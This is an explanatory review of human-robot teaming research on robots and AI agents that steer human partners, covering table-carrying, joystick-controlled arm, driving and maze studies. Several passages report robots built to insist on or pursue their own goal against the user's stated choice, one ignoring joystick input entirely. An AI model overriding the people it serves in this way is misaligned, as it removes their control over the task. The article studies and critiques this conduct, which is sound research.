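# How robots and AI agents steer human teammates toward better joint performance

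## What it means to steer a teammate

Human-machine teaming is the study of how people work with robots and software agents on a shared task, such as carrying a table through a door, assembling a part or running the kitchen in a video game. Most machine teammates work out how the person likes to do things and adapt to it. Some steer the person, which means they choose actions or words to change what the person does instead of only adapting to it. They do this because the team would do better if the person did the task differently.

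*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a common method in which the robot uses an explicit model of what the person wants to pick actions that will soon put the person in a position to behave as the designers hope. Later systems infer the person's broader strategy from repeated encounters, and some use offline reinforcement learning to learn how to influence people from recorded behaviour alone.

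### Adapting and steering

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a shared task as a game for two players. At each step the robot and the person both act on the same situation, and their actions together produce a numerical reward. The robot's designers want it to maximise the total reward over the whole task. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The robot has one and so, in effect, does the person, although nobody has written the person's down. Joint performance is the score, speed or success of the pair as a whole. In a fully cooperative task the partners share one reward, so the robot's reward and joint performance are effectively the same. They differ when the designers give the robot a goal that the person does not share.

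The robot controls only its own half of each pair of actions and has to predict the other half. If the person's next action depends only on the current situation, the robot can do no better than learn the person's policy and respond to it. But if the person's next action also depends on what the robot has done recently, everything the robot does both moves the task along and changes what the person will do next. A robot that plans for both effects will sometimes accept a worse step now so that its partner is better placed later. Nikolaidis and colleagues defend such planning by arguing that robots increasingly have information that the people beside them lack.

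Many tasks have several workable solutions, as when drivers can all keep right or all keep left. A convention is the solution a particular pair has settled on, and one convention may work much better than another. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) argues that current agents defer to their partners because of how developers train them. A developer typically builds simulated partners, each committed to a single convention, and has the new agent practise with all of them. The agent learns to identify its partner's convention and follow it, however poor, because it has never met a partner who would have switched. Two such agents can also get stuck, each making non-committal moves while it waits for the other to commit.

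### Why people play below their best

Suboptimal play is behaviour that earns the team less than the person could achieve, judged by a stated measure of success. Sometimes people play suboptimally because they lack information. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) describes a cook who starts chopping tomatoes because they are nearby. The robot helping the cook is clumsy at plating, so the meal would be ready sooner if the person plated and the robot made the salad, but the person may not know this.

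Habit is another cause. A pair can keep using a poor plan only because both of them used it last time. When economists have groups play the same coordination game over many rounds, the groups tend to stay with the outcome of the first.

People also misjudge what their partner is going to do. The standard test is the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose "stag" or "hare". Stag pays best if both choose it, and hare is safer for anyone who doubts the other player. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. In two of the eighteen versions of the game, nobody was choosing stag by the eighth round, although everyone would have earned more if all had chosen it. Players tended to choose stag more often in versions where they could have more doubt about their partner and still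 do best by choosing it, but versions with similar room for doubt produced very different results.

How a robot can help depends on why the person isn't following the better plan. If the person has wrongly guessed what the robot will do, the robot can correct that guess by continuing to do its part of the plan. This may help much less if the person doesn't know the plan is better, at least until the two have followed it together once.

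### Ten rounds on plan A or plan B

A small example shows when steering gains a team more than it loses. A robot and a person each choose plan A or plan B, for ten rounds. The team earns 10 for a round if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The person starts with B. If the robot follows the person, the team earns 6 in every round, or 60 in total.

If the robot chooses A every time, the first round is a mismatch and earns nothing. If the person switches to A with probability *p* after each mismatch and then stays there, the expected number of mismatches over ten rounds is (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰) / *p*. When *p* is 0.5, the pair can expect about two mismatches and 80 points. When *p* is 0.2, it can expect about 4.5 mismatches and 55 points, which is less than if the robot had left the person alone. Insisting on A earns more only if it causes fewer than four mismatches on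 average, which requires *p* to be above about 0.23.

The length of the task matters as much as the person's flexibility:

| Rounds | Robot follows the person on B | Robot insists on A, *p* = 0.5 | Robot insists on A, *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 31 | 16 |
| 10 | 60 | 80 | 55 |
| 20 | 120 | 180 | 151 |

Even the reluctant person is worth steering over twenty rounds, but over five, steering even the flexible person barely breaks even. These are averages, and at *p* = 0.2, about 13 percent of pairs would go through all ten rounds without a match and finish with nothing, which is hard to defend to the human teammate. The robot also usually does not know *p* and has to estimate it during the task, as the table-carrying robot in the next case does.

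Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009) analyzed an earlier version of this problem, with two software agents, in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*. Instead of switching at random, their teammate looks at its partner's last few moves, assumes the partner will keep acting in those proportions, and picks the best reply. Under the payoffs above, A is the better choice for a teammate who believes the robot's probability of choosing A, *q*, is above 37.5 percent (the point where 10*q* overtakes 6(1 − *q*)). A teammate who remembers only the last move would therefore switch after one mismatch, and the team would earn 90. A teammate who remembers four moves would need to see A twice, and the team would earn 80.

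In an example from Stone and colleagues, two agents each have three actions. They start at a payoff of 25, and the best combination yields 40. The leading agent can switch immediately to its part of the best combination, which yields 0 in the next round and 40 after that, or it can first take a middle action, which yields 10, then 33, then 40. Compared with earning 40 in every round, including the first, the immediate switch loses 55 in total and the detour loses 52. Leading a teammate gradually can therefore work better than changing abruptly. If the teammate never adapts, the leader does best to follow the teammate.

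People also steer each other. In *Convergence* (Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues, 2012), 64 students played payoff games for twenty rounds with the same partner. These were not pure team games, since each player had separate payoffs. Each game had one stable combination of fixed choices, where neither player could gain by changing their choice alone. About half the pairs reached it. In those pairs, one player had often acted as a "teacher", choosing their part of the combination at a short-term loss until the partner caught on. One teacher did this in seven of the first eight rounds before the partner switched for good in round nine. In many of the pairs that never reached the combination, a player had tried to teach and then given up.

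An agent that tries to steer a rigid partner loses little if it gives up in time. Sriraman and colleagues trained their agents with some partners that could follow several conventions, though never all of them, and others that could follow only one. In a simple matching game with a partner fixed on the worst convention, the trained agent tried for a better one for three to six steps before going along, while most older methods gave in within one to three. Across three tasks, when some conventions gave higher rewards than others, the new agents got 10 to 50 percent more reward than the older ones with adaptable partners and up to 5 percent less with rigid ones. That is a good tradeoff, but every partner in these tests was a program. A person may be annoyed by three to six rounds of apparent obstinacy, or take it for incompetence.

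The robot in the ten-round example can only choose A or B, but real systems have more ways to exert influence. Explicit suggestion means openly telling the partner what to do, through words, signs or displays. In the maze game in *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, language models that gave the person the first move always recommended a direction as well. Implicit steering works through task actions alone, as when a cooking robot sets a plate within the person's reach or stands between the person and the tomatoes.

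### Three questions for every experiment

A report that a machine "improved team performance" can mean several things. It helps to ask what baseline the team was compared with, whose measure of performance was used, and whether the person changed or the machine only played its own part well.

The usual baseline is one-way adaptation, in which the machine always follows the person's preference. In the ten-round example that baseline earns 60, so 80 is a large improvement, but a robot that could earn 9 a round by working alone would earn 90. Some researchers choose a baseline that isolates the effect of the influence. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025) compared a robot that signals through its movements with controllers that had no signalling mechanism. Li and colleagues show why the comparison should also include the machine's solo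 score. They first had each language model solve fifty mazes alone. GPT 5.6 Sol solved all of them and Command R solved 22 percent. Each model then shared a maze with a person, and either of the two could reach the goal. GPT 5.6 Sol and two other strong models made the first move themselves nearly every time, unless the person had the shorter route. When the person did, these models brought them in about 80 percent of the time. Command R passed 60 to 65 percent of its turns to the person, whoever was closer. Someone who counted only how often the person took part might have rated Command R the best collaborator of the four. The human players were four of the paper's own authors, so the figures describe these sessions and not people in general.

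The experimenter usually decides what counts as success. Hong and colleagues used a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soups against the clock, and in some tasks they doubled the reward for soups made only of tomatoes. Someone who cooks onion soup plays well under the ordinary rules but badly under the new reward, and so becomes a candidate for steering. Hong and colleagues warn that although an agent that knows more than the person can act as a coach, one with the wrong objective will push people towards worse results and record the change as an improvement. Nikolaidis and colleagues found a similar problem when people used a joystick to direct a robot arm. A robot that ignored the user and always went for the goal it rated highest got the top score by definition, since the score was the robot's own, but users trusted it less.

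Whether the person changed is the hardest of the three to establish, because a team's score doesn't show how much each member contributed. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2025) paired 36 people with four *Overcooked* agents and counted how often one partner's action set up a useful action by the other, such as leaving an onion on the counter for the partner to put in the pot. This count correlated strongly with the team's reward (0.81) in a kitchen that forced the two to cooperate, but only weakly (0.19) in one where either player could manage alone. In the second kitchen, the agents left between 70 and 98 percent of the people's attempts at cooperation unanswered. A good score there could mean that the agent was cooking by itself, or that the person was making up for the agent's failure to cooperate.

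One way to test whether an agent steers its teammate is to pair it with a partner it cannot influence. Hong and colleagues used a scripted partner that always picked up onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents then scored about the same, so the steering agent's advantage with real people had to come from how those people responded to it. Similarly, *ConventionPlay* loses its lead over other methods when the partner cannot switch. Hong and colleagues also point out that their teams scored more towards the end of a session than at the start, but this is weaker evidence because people get better at a video game with practice, whoever they are playing with.

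## The table-carrying robot that decides when to insist

The robot in the ten-round example needs to estimate *p*, the chance that the person will switch. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a robot that estimates *p* from the person's first few moves and uses the estimate to decide how long to keep insisting.

In the main test, a person and HERB, a mobile robot that can handle objects, have to carry a table out of a room. They must first rotate the table, and either direction will work. Turning it clockwise leaves the robot facing the door, while turning it anticlockwise leaves the robot facing away. The robot's sensor points forward, so it can see the exit only after the clockwise turn, which makes the pair less likely to hit something. A person who doesn't know about the sensor has no reason to prefer that turn.

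If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move, so either can block the other. With a stubborn partner, the robot will never leave the room unless it gives way. But if it always gives way, it will leave backwards with anyone who starts by turning the table anticlockwise.

### A partner who switches with probability α

Nikolaidis and colleagues call each complete way of doing the task a mode, and the table task has two. When the person and the robot follow different modes, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. This α is the person's adaptability and plays the same role as *p*. It ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches after a single disagreement.

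The model's full name is the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model because it assumes that people react only to the last few steps, a number written as *k*. It also assumes that the person infers the robot's mode from whichever one it followed most often in those steps. The idea of limited memory goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people rarely have the time or mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. Limiting memory also keeps the computation manageable, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with *k*. The model allows a small probability of random moves, so that one stray click doesn't count as evidence about α.

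*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, the paper by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues that introduced the model, shows why the choice of *k* matters. In a pilot study, 30 people worked with a robot that assumed a memory of one step. In 23 percent of the sessions, the robot and the person kept switching plans at the same time, like pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side. The robot gave way just as the person switched to its plan, so they still disagreed. The person then went back to their original direction, which the robot had just tried. The robot took this as a sign of adaptability and started insisting again, although the person was actually sticking to their own plan. Some of these people were very unhappy with the robot. With a memory of three steps, the robot interprets the same move as stubbornness and gives way. The main experiments used that version.

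The robot can see the angle of the table and everyone's recent moves, but not α. This makes its planning problem a mixed-observability Markov decision process, in which some of the relevant facts are visible and others are hidden. The robot keeps a probability for each of five possible values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). The task has 734 visible situations, so there are 3,670 combinations of situation and α. Before the task starts, an approximate solver works out which action has the highest expected reward in each situation, given the probabilities on α. During the task, the robot looks up its action, watches what the person does and updates the probabilities.

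The planner produces behaviour like "try twice, then give up" without anyone writing it as a rule, because pushing against the person takes time but also shows how they respond. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that in longer tasks, the robot might disagree even with a person who is already doing the right thing. It would do so at a stage where disagreement does little harm, to learn how adaptable the person is before a stage where it matters more.

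### What the robot learns from one refusal

Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities on the five values of α. It has been turning the table clockwise against a person who wants to go anticlockwise, and at the next step the person pushes anticlockwise again. Someone with adaptability α refuses to switch with probability 1 − α. The robot multiplies each starting probability by the matching value of 1 − α and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

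| α | Starting probability | Chance of refusing | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of α | 0.5 | | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Whether the robot should go on insisting depends on what the two outcomes are worth. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave the better way of carrying the table a reward of 20 and the other way 15, with a discount of 0.9, so that each lost step takes a tenth off whatever the team eventually earns. If the robot gives way now, the team gets 15. If it insists for one more step, that step is lost whatever happens. The person then switches with probability *m*, the current mean of α, and the team gets 20. Otherwise the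 robot gives way and the team gets 15. Insisting is therefore worth

0.9 × (20*m* + 15(1 − *m*)) = 13.5 + 4.5*m*,

which is more than 15 only if *m* is above 1/3. At the start *m* is 0.5 and insisting is worth 15.75, so the robot insists. After one refusal *m* is 0.25 and insisting is worth about 14.6, so the robot gives way. Planning further ahead would not change this, because each further refusal only lowers *m*.

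How long a person has to put up with an uncooperative robot depends heavily on the reward its designers chose for the better way. If that reward were 30, the same robot would insist four times before giving way, while at 16 it would never insist.

This simplifies the real planner, which considers the whole rest of the task, including the several turns it takes to rotate the table. The real robot also learns nothing from the first clash. As Nikolaidis and colleagues note, the person has not yet seen the robot act, so pushing the other way is not a refusal. The starting probabilities don't have to be equal, either. For the 2017 study with the rewards of 20 and 15, the researchers estimated them from earlier participants' behavior by dividing the number of times each person switched by the number of times that person had disagreed with the robot.

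### How many people switched

The 69 participants in the main experiment, recruited online, clicked buttons to choose a direction instead of handling a real table. If the robot had chosen the same direction, they saw a video of the table turning. If not, the table stayed still and they saw a message about the disagreement. To get participants to start with the worse plan, the researchers told them that the table was already turned slightly anticlockwise, which made the worse position look closer. They excluded anyone who still preferred the robot's plan.

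Each participant worked with one of three robots. The fixed robot always pushed clockwise, and the steering robot used the planner. The third robot, the baseline for one-way adaptation, learned the person's preference through cross-training, in which the two do the task once, swap roles so the person can demonstrate what they want from the robot, and then do the task again.

With the steering robot, 13 of 23 people (57 percent) finished with the robot facing the door, compared with 6 of 23 (26 percent) after cross-training. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.036). The cross-trained robot was designed to follow people, but it also began by pushing clockwise, before it had learned anything, and some people changed their plan.

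The fixed robot did best on this measure, since the task could not end until the person gave in. The argument for the steering robot is that it gets part of this gain without losing people's trust. On a five-point scale, people rated the steering robot more trustworthy than the fixed one, though the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). The researchers had also expected people to be more satisfied with the steering robot, but found no significant difference. They could rule out that the steering robot scored more than half a point below cross-training on trust, on how reasonable people found its actions, or on how well people felt they had collaborated with it.

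The participants' comments help explain the ratings. A fifth of those who worked with the fixed robot criticised its behaviour, and one called it "stubborn". About a quarter of those with the steering robot said it had adapted to them or understood where they wanted to go. Several people who switched had noticed that the robot's goal differed from theirs but put this down to a physical limitation, guessing for example that it couldn't move backwards.

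These results measure only whether people switched. The claim that switching helped assumes that a robot facing the door does a better job, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test this because no robot had to find a door. The switching does seem repeatable. When Nikolaidis and colleagues used the same table task again, 60 percent of people adapted to a robot that steered only through its actions, and everyone did when it could also give spoken commands.

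### Giving way teaches people to wait

If a robot gives way to stubborn people, they might come to trust it and follow it the next time. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this by having 43 people do the table task twice, resetting the robot's estimate of their adaptability, and then having them do the task twice more.

Only the first half of the prediction was correct. People who had refused to switch trusted the robot more after it gave way to them, but they did not become more willing to follow it. In the first part, 47 percent of participants ended up following the robot's plan, compared with 53 percent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone who had switched stayed with the robot's plan, and only three of those who had refused (13 percent) changed their minds.

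Nikolaidis and colleagues think these people saw no reason to change because they had already finished the task their own way. They had also become more confident in their ability to do the task. At the start, the people most likely to switch were those who trusted the robot most and themselves least. This is a little worrying, because neither trust in the robot nor self-confidence depends on whether the robot's plan is any good. Lowering people's confidence might well make them adapt more, though it would be a strange way to improve a team. The researchers suggest testing this in a follow-up experiment, for instance by explaining the task less fully or introducing failures.

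A second task gave clearer signs of what people learn from a robot that gives way. The person and the robot walk towards each other down a hallway and have to pass on opposite sides. When 65 people did only this task, 48 percent changed sides for the robot. Another 58 people did the table task first. Of those who had refused to switch in the table task, 79 percent refused again in the hallway. Of those who had switched, half changed sides in the hallway and half refused. So adaptability carries over weakly from one task to another, with a person's behaviour in the first task accounting for about 12 percent of the variation in the second.

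Many people who refused both times said they had expected the robot to back down. One knew from the table task that HERB would eventually move, "so I stood my ground". Others had reasons specific to hallways. Among those who had followed the robot with the table but not in the hallway, 29 percent said they were already on the correct side because people should walk on the right.

This is a problem for the model, which treats α as a fixed trait of the person throughout the task. The hallway answers suggest that α also depends on what the person expects the robot to do, and each time the robot gives way, the person learns to expect it to do so again. Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed that the more adaptable people think the robot is, the less they adapt, but left the idea for later work.

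The hallway also shows that the "better" choice in these experiments can be arbitrary. The researchers asked people which side they preferred, then made that same side the robot's optimal one to guarantee a conflict. Passing on the other side would have worked equally well. The 48 percent therefore measures how many people will step aside for a robot, not whether the pair did any better.

### A joystick that the robot can ignore

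In the table task, a stubborn person can stop the robot by pushing back. Someone controlling a robot arm with a joystick can't stop it this way, because the arm does all the moving and the joystick only sends it signals. A robot designed only to reach the best goal would ignore the joystick entirely. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) adapts the planner to this setting, which matters for people with limited use of their arms who rely on a robotic one.

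Their solution was to deduct 0.32 points from the robot's score for each step in which it is clearly heading for a different goal from the person's. With a stubborn person, these losses add up until they outweigh the benefit of the better goal, so the robot does what the person wants. With an adaptable person, the robot predicts that the disagreement will end soon and keeps heading for the better goal. In the experiment, the better goal earned 11 points and the other earned 10, so three steps of open disagreement would cancel almost all of the difference.

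The robot also has to work out what the person wants, because people overshoot with joysticks and push them the wrong way by mistake. It therefore estimates the person's current goal and their adaptability at the same time. The penalty for disagreeing with the person depends on how obvious the disagreement is to them. If there is one bottle on the left and another on the right, an arm moving straight ahead could be going to either, so the penalty is only partial. According to the overview of this research by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot starts by moving straight ahead. A person who keeps pushing the joystick to the left is probably stubborn, and one who begins to follow the arm is probably adaptable.

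The penalty doesn't fully protect a stubborn user. In simulations, people with an α of 0 sometimes still ended up at the robot's preferred goal. They had started by pushing forward, and by the time the robot identified them as stubborn, the arm was so close to the other bottle that the robot carried on. If the designers remove the penalty, the robot always goes to the goal it rates higher. If they instead fix α at 0 and make the two goals equally valuable, it always goes where the person wants.

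This time the 51 participants worked with a real robot arm. Each of them practised with the joystick and then cleared two bottles from a table, three times over. Before starting, they said which bottle they wanted the robot to pick up first. The experimenters then set the other bottle as the optimal goal. Again there were three versions of the robot, and each person worked with only one:

- The no-adaptation robot always went to the bottle that the experimenters had set as optimal, whatever the person did with the joystick.
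- The mutual-adaptation robot used the planner.
- The one-way robot worked out which bottle the person wanted and helped them reach it.

In the mutual-adaptation group, 9 of 16 people ended on the optimal bottle in the last round, and 12 of 16 reached it at least once. At least three people therefore went along with the robot in an earlier round and then returned to their own choice. With the one-way robot, only 2 of 17 people ever changed goals. This comparison is good evidence that the robot caused the change, since both groups had the same bottles and the same amount of practice. When the researchers interviewed those who had changed their preference, only one gave a reason unrelated to the robot.

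Trust in the mutual-adaptation robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, and ratings of how well the person and robot collaborated averaged 3.91. Both were significantly higher than for the no-adaptation robot. The one-way robot got the highest trust ratings, but they were not significantly higher than the mutual-adaptation robot's. With only 16 and 17 people in the two groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

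The trust comparison with the no-adaptation robot has another weakness. The researchers told people in the other two groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They report no such warning for the people whose robot always ignored their inputs. Some of the distrust may have come from surprise, or from thinking the joystick was broken.

The biggest limitation is how the experimenters decided which bottle was better. The two bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and the experimenters treated whichever one the person hadn't picked as optimal. This was meant to imitate cases where the robot knows something useful, for example that one bottle is too heavy or that reaching for it would knock over the other. But neither bottle was actually better, so participants had no way to find out whether the robot was right. The experiment shows that a robot can get about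 half of people to change an arbitrary choice while they go on trusting it, but it can't show that people would change a choice they had a good reason for, or that they would be better off.

The scores call for the same caution, and they are less meaningful than the number of people who changed their minds. In the last round, the mutual-adaptation teams averaged about 10.6 points, compared with 10 for a team that always takes the person's bottle. That is an improvement of less than 6 percent, and its size depends on point values the researchers chose. With rewards of 20 and 10, they could have reported a much larger gain from the same nine people, although those rewards would also have let the robot insist for longer.

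### Partial adaptation and limited patience

The model assumes that a person who adapts takes over the robot's whole plan, an assumption the same research group soon questioned. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that clears a table without knowing where one of the bins is. It reaches for a bottle and pushes another bin off the edge. Next time, the person will probably move the bins out of the way. But they still don't know that a second bottle is too heavy for the robot to lift, so they won't think of emptying it. They have adapted to the one action they saw without learning the rest of the robot's plan.

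In the revised model, the person always chooses what seems best given their beliefs about the robot, which may be wrong. Each time the robot tries an action, the person learns the true results of that action with probability α. The robot may therefore fail on purpose early on, so that the person learns its limits while enough rounds remain to benefit. In an experiment with human participants, teams did significantly better with this robot than with robots that assumed complete adaptation. This steering is easier to defend than pushing the table the other way, because the person gets accurate information about the robot and makes their own decision.

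*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) drops the assumption that α stays fixed. It models a person and a robot carrying an object past obstacles. The person's stubbornness grows exponentially as the team keeps moving away from the routes the person probably prefers. The robot leads at first, but gives more weight to the person's likely preferences as stubbornness rises. Once stubbornness passes a threshold, the robot follows the person for the rest of the trip. To estimate how quickly people lose patience, the researchers showed 20 participants videos of a robot leading the way and asked when they would stop following it.

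In simulations based on these answers, the robot sometimes succeeded without changing the person's priorities. It led the team far enough along its own route that, when the person took over, that route was also the best by the person's own standards. In one of the four layouts, this lowered the average score for distance and collision risk combined, where lower is better, from about 2,280 to 1,767 with people of medium or high patience, but only to about 2,214 with impatient people. Nobody has yet carried anything with this robot, so the gains depend on real people losing patience as the model predicts.

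The finding that steering reduces trust only slightly also looks less secure over longer periods. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, put 30 people in a driving simulator, where an automated car tried to merge into their lane 20 times in a row. Each person faced three versions of the car. The first was predictable and yielded to them. The second was hard to predict, so that drivers would stay cautious and let it in. The third was adaptive. It was normally predictable, but behaved like the second when too few of its recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

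Drivers learned to take advantage of the yielding car and gave it less and less room, like the people who stood their ground in the hallway. The adaptive car held drivers back about as well as the always unpredictable one. Median trust on a seven-point scale was 5 for the yielding car, 3 for the adaptive car and 2 for the unpredictable one. Median comfort was 5, 4 and 2. Adapting recovered some of the trust that the unpredictable car lost, but Mun and colleagues found that drivers were still significantly less comfortable with the adaptive car than with the yielding one.

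The contrast with the 2017 studies may arise partly because the joystick users met their robot only three times. The tasks also differ in who benefits. Two people carrying a table both want to get it through the door, while a driver who lets a car merge gives up some progress.

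## Telling a partner what to do versus showing it

The table-carrying robot can only push, and its partner has to guess why. A robot that can speak could ask for a clockwise turn. In the study where everyone followed a robot that could also give commands, Nikolaidis and colleagues compared the command "Let's rotate the table clockwise" with the statement "I think I know the best way of doing the task". The statement didn't tell people what to do, but the researchers hoped it would make them more willing to follow the robot.

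### Compliance, a second unknown

Someone who won't give in to a push may still do what the robot asks. The planner therefore also estimates the person's compliance, *c*, which is the probability that they switch to the robot's plan after a spoken command. The probability that they switch after a push is still α. The robot considers the same five values for *c* as for α, and each refusal lowers its estimate of *c* after a command or α after a push.

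Nikolaidis and colleagues estimated the starting probabilities for both numbers from people doing the table task. In one version the robot only pushed the other way, and in another it also told people which way to turn. They measured each person's compliance as the share of commands that made the person switch. Most people switched after the first command, so the robot initially assigns commands a higher chance of working than pushing.

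In the earlier example, the robot gave way after one refused push because giving way was worth 15, slightly more than pushing again. Now suppose the robot can also give a command, and the mean of *c* is 0.8. A command uses up a step, as a push does, so by the same formula its value is 13.5 + 4.5 × 0.8 = 17.1, and the robot uses it instead of giving way. Pushing first still makes sense because, unlike a command, a push turns the table if the person happens to agree. In simulations, the robot pushed twice, then gave a command, and gave way if the simulated person ignored the command too.

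"I think I know the best way" doesn't name a direction, so the model treats it as raising α itself. To estimate the increase, the researchers had people do the task twice. In the second round, the robot began with the statement and aimed for the opposite of whatever each person had ended up doing in the first. Most people became very adaptable, though some of the stubborn ones did not change. Because everyone heard the statement in the second round, this estimate can't separate its effect from that of having done the task before.

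### Everyone followed the command

For the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept 151 after excluding those who already preferred the robot's plan, failed an attention check or left data incomplete. Each person worked with one of three robots. With the robot that only pushed, 60 percent of people ended up following its plan. With the robot that could say it thought it knew best, 79 percent did, and with the one that could give commands, 100 percent did. Commands worked significantly better than either alternative, but the difference between 79 and 60 percent was not significant.

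People who switched after a single disagreement never heard the robot speak, so its speech could affect only the others. If the groups were otherwise alike, the claim to know best got about half of the people who would not have switched through pushing alone to switch, and the command got all of them to.

The researchers also asked people to rate the robot's trustworthiness on a five-point scale, and tested whether the average ratings were within half a point of each other. The test showed this for the commanding robot and the silent one, but not for the robot that claimed to know best and the silent one. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the robot that claimed to know best failed to retain people's trust. This is a little too strong, because failing to show that two ratings are close doesn't show that one is lower.

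People's comments support the idea that they doubted the claim. One wrote that the robot "felt like he knew better than humans", and another wondered whether someone had programmed it to oppose them. Those who heard the command were often more generous. Some thought the robot wanted to be in control, but others came up with reasons for its behavior, such as "it wanted to see the doorway", which was the true reason even though the robot had never mentioned it.

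### Why a claim to know best did worse

Nikolaidis and colleagues first suspected that the words "I think" were the problem, so they had the robot say the more assertive "I know the best way of doing the task" to 52 new people. Ninety percent adapted, which was not significantly more than the earlier 79 percent, and trust was about the same. People still didn't believe the robot. One said it "was wrong, which made me not trust it".

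The researchers' main explanation is that people could not check the robot's claim. By contrast, in a driving study they cite, a car explained its braking by saying that there was an obstacle ahead, which the driver could see. Such messages improved driving, while messages that only announced the braking made it worse. People may also have found it rude for the robot to say that it knew best without saying why.

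Another suggestion is that people follow machines they see as authorities. Nikolaidis and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated fire alarm, in which half of the participants were willing to follow an emergency guide robot they had just watched navigate badly. Authority may help explain why people obey robots at all, but it can't easily explain why the command did better, since both sentences came from the same robot. A simpler possibility is that people can assume there is a good reason for a command, while a claim to superior knowledge may prompt them to ask whether it is true.

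In the 2018 version of the study, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested a concrete reason: "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera." People were significantly more likely to adapt when the robot could say this. The problem with the original statement may therefore have been that it was vague, not that it gave an explanation instead of a command.

The 100 percent figure also depends on how little the command asked of people, since they had no good reason to prefer their own direction. They would presumably have followed a mistaken command just as readily, because nothing in the task let them tell that it was mistaken.

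### Explaining what the person has missed

People are harder to persuade when their own choice looks correct to them. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) presents a robot built for this situation. The robot assumes that a person who plays badly is acting sensibly but doesn't know about part of the reward. For example, someone who heads for a square worth 10 points when another is worth 100 probably doesn't know about the second square.

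The robot begins with a list of everything that affects the reward. For every possible combination of these items, it works out how a sensible player who knew about only those items would act, and it finds the combination that best fits the person's moves. Then it simulates the rest of the task to see where this understanding would lead. It repeats the simulation with one missing item added at a time, and picks the item that would improve the result most. If speaking is worth more than staying silent, the robot tells the person that their move will lead to failure and which part of the reward they have overlooked. The number of combinations doubles with each item, so three items give eight combinations and twenty give more than a million.

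In the experiment, 26 people each played a version of Sudoku with a robot arm, using coloured blocks on a six-by-six board. No row could contain the same colour twice, and blocks of the same colour could not touch, even diagonally. The person and the robot each filled the three rows nearest to them, working towards the middle. Before placing a block, the person had to solve a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to interrupt. The robot interrupted whenever the block would make the board impossible to complete. It warned some people only that the move would cause failure, and it also told others which rule they would end up breaking.

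With the bare warning, 8 of 10 games failed because the person placed a bad block anyway, compared with 2 of 10 with the explanation. The remaining six people made no mistakes, so the robot never interrupted them. Tabrez and colleagues had not predicted the difference in failures; they expected the warnings mainly to affect how long the games took. The samples are tiny, but a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

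The robot knew every solution to the board, so all its warnings were correct. People ignored them because the moves looked legal. One participant said the robot "was not giving me the reasons why the move was wrong". The group with explanations had two failures. One person was too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot was saying, and the other had started to see it as a competitor.

The method assumes that people don't know the rule they are about to break. These participants probably did, because they had learned the rules and solved test puzzles before they started. They probably just hadn't seen that far ahead, so naming the rule may have helped by showing them where to look. They also rated the robot as significantly more helpful when it gave reasons than when it only gave warnings, but not as significantly more intelligent.

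### When an interruption is worth its cost

Even a correct, well-explained suggestion takes time and attention. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) presents a planner that therefore chooses when to communicate, and reports that the planner improved collaboration with human participants. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) applies a similar idea to a coach that watches a team without taking part.

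The coach first learns from recordings how team members behave when they are pursuing each part of the task. During a new task, it uses their moves to infer what each of them is trying to do. It then estimates the score the team will get if everyone carries on, and the score they would get with the best combination of plans. The difference is the benefit of speaking up. The coach interrupts only if

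benefit − *c* > δ,

where *c* is now the cost of an interruption, not compliance, and δ is a safety margin that keeps the coach from interrupting for small gains.

Seo and colleagues tested this only on simulated teams, whose members always took the advice. The coach inferred their plans correctly more than 80 percent of the time in two tasks and about 60 percent in two others. Even with these errors, a few interruptions improved the teams' scores. Directing the team at every step produced the highest task scores but required many more interruptions.

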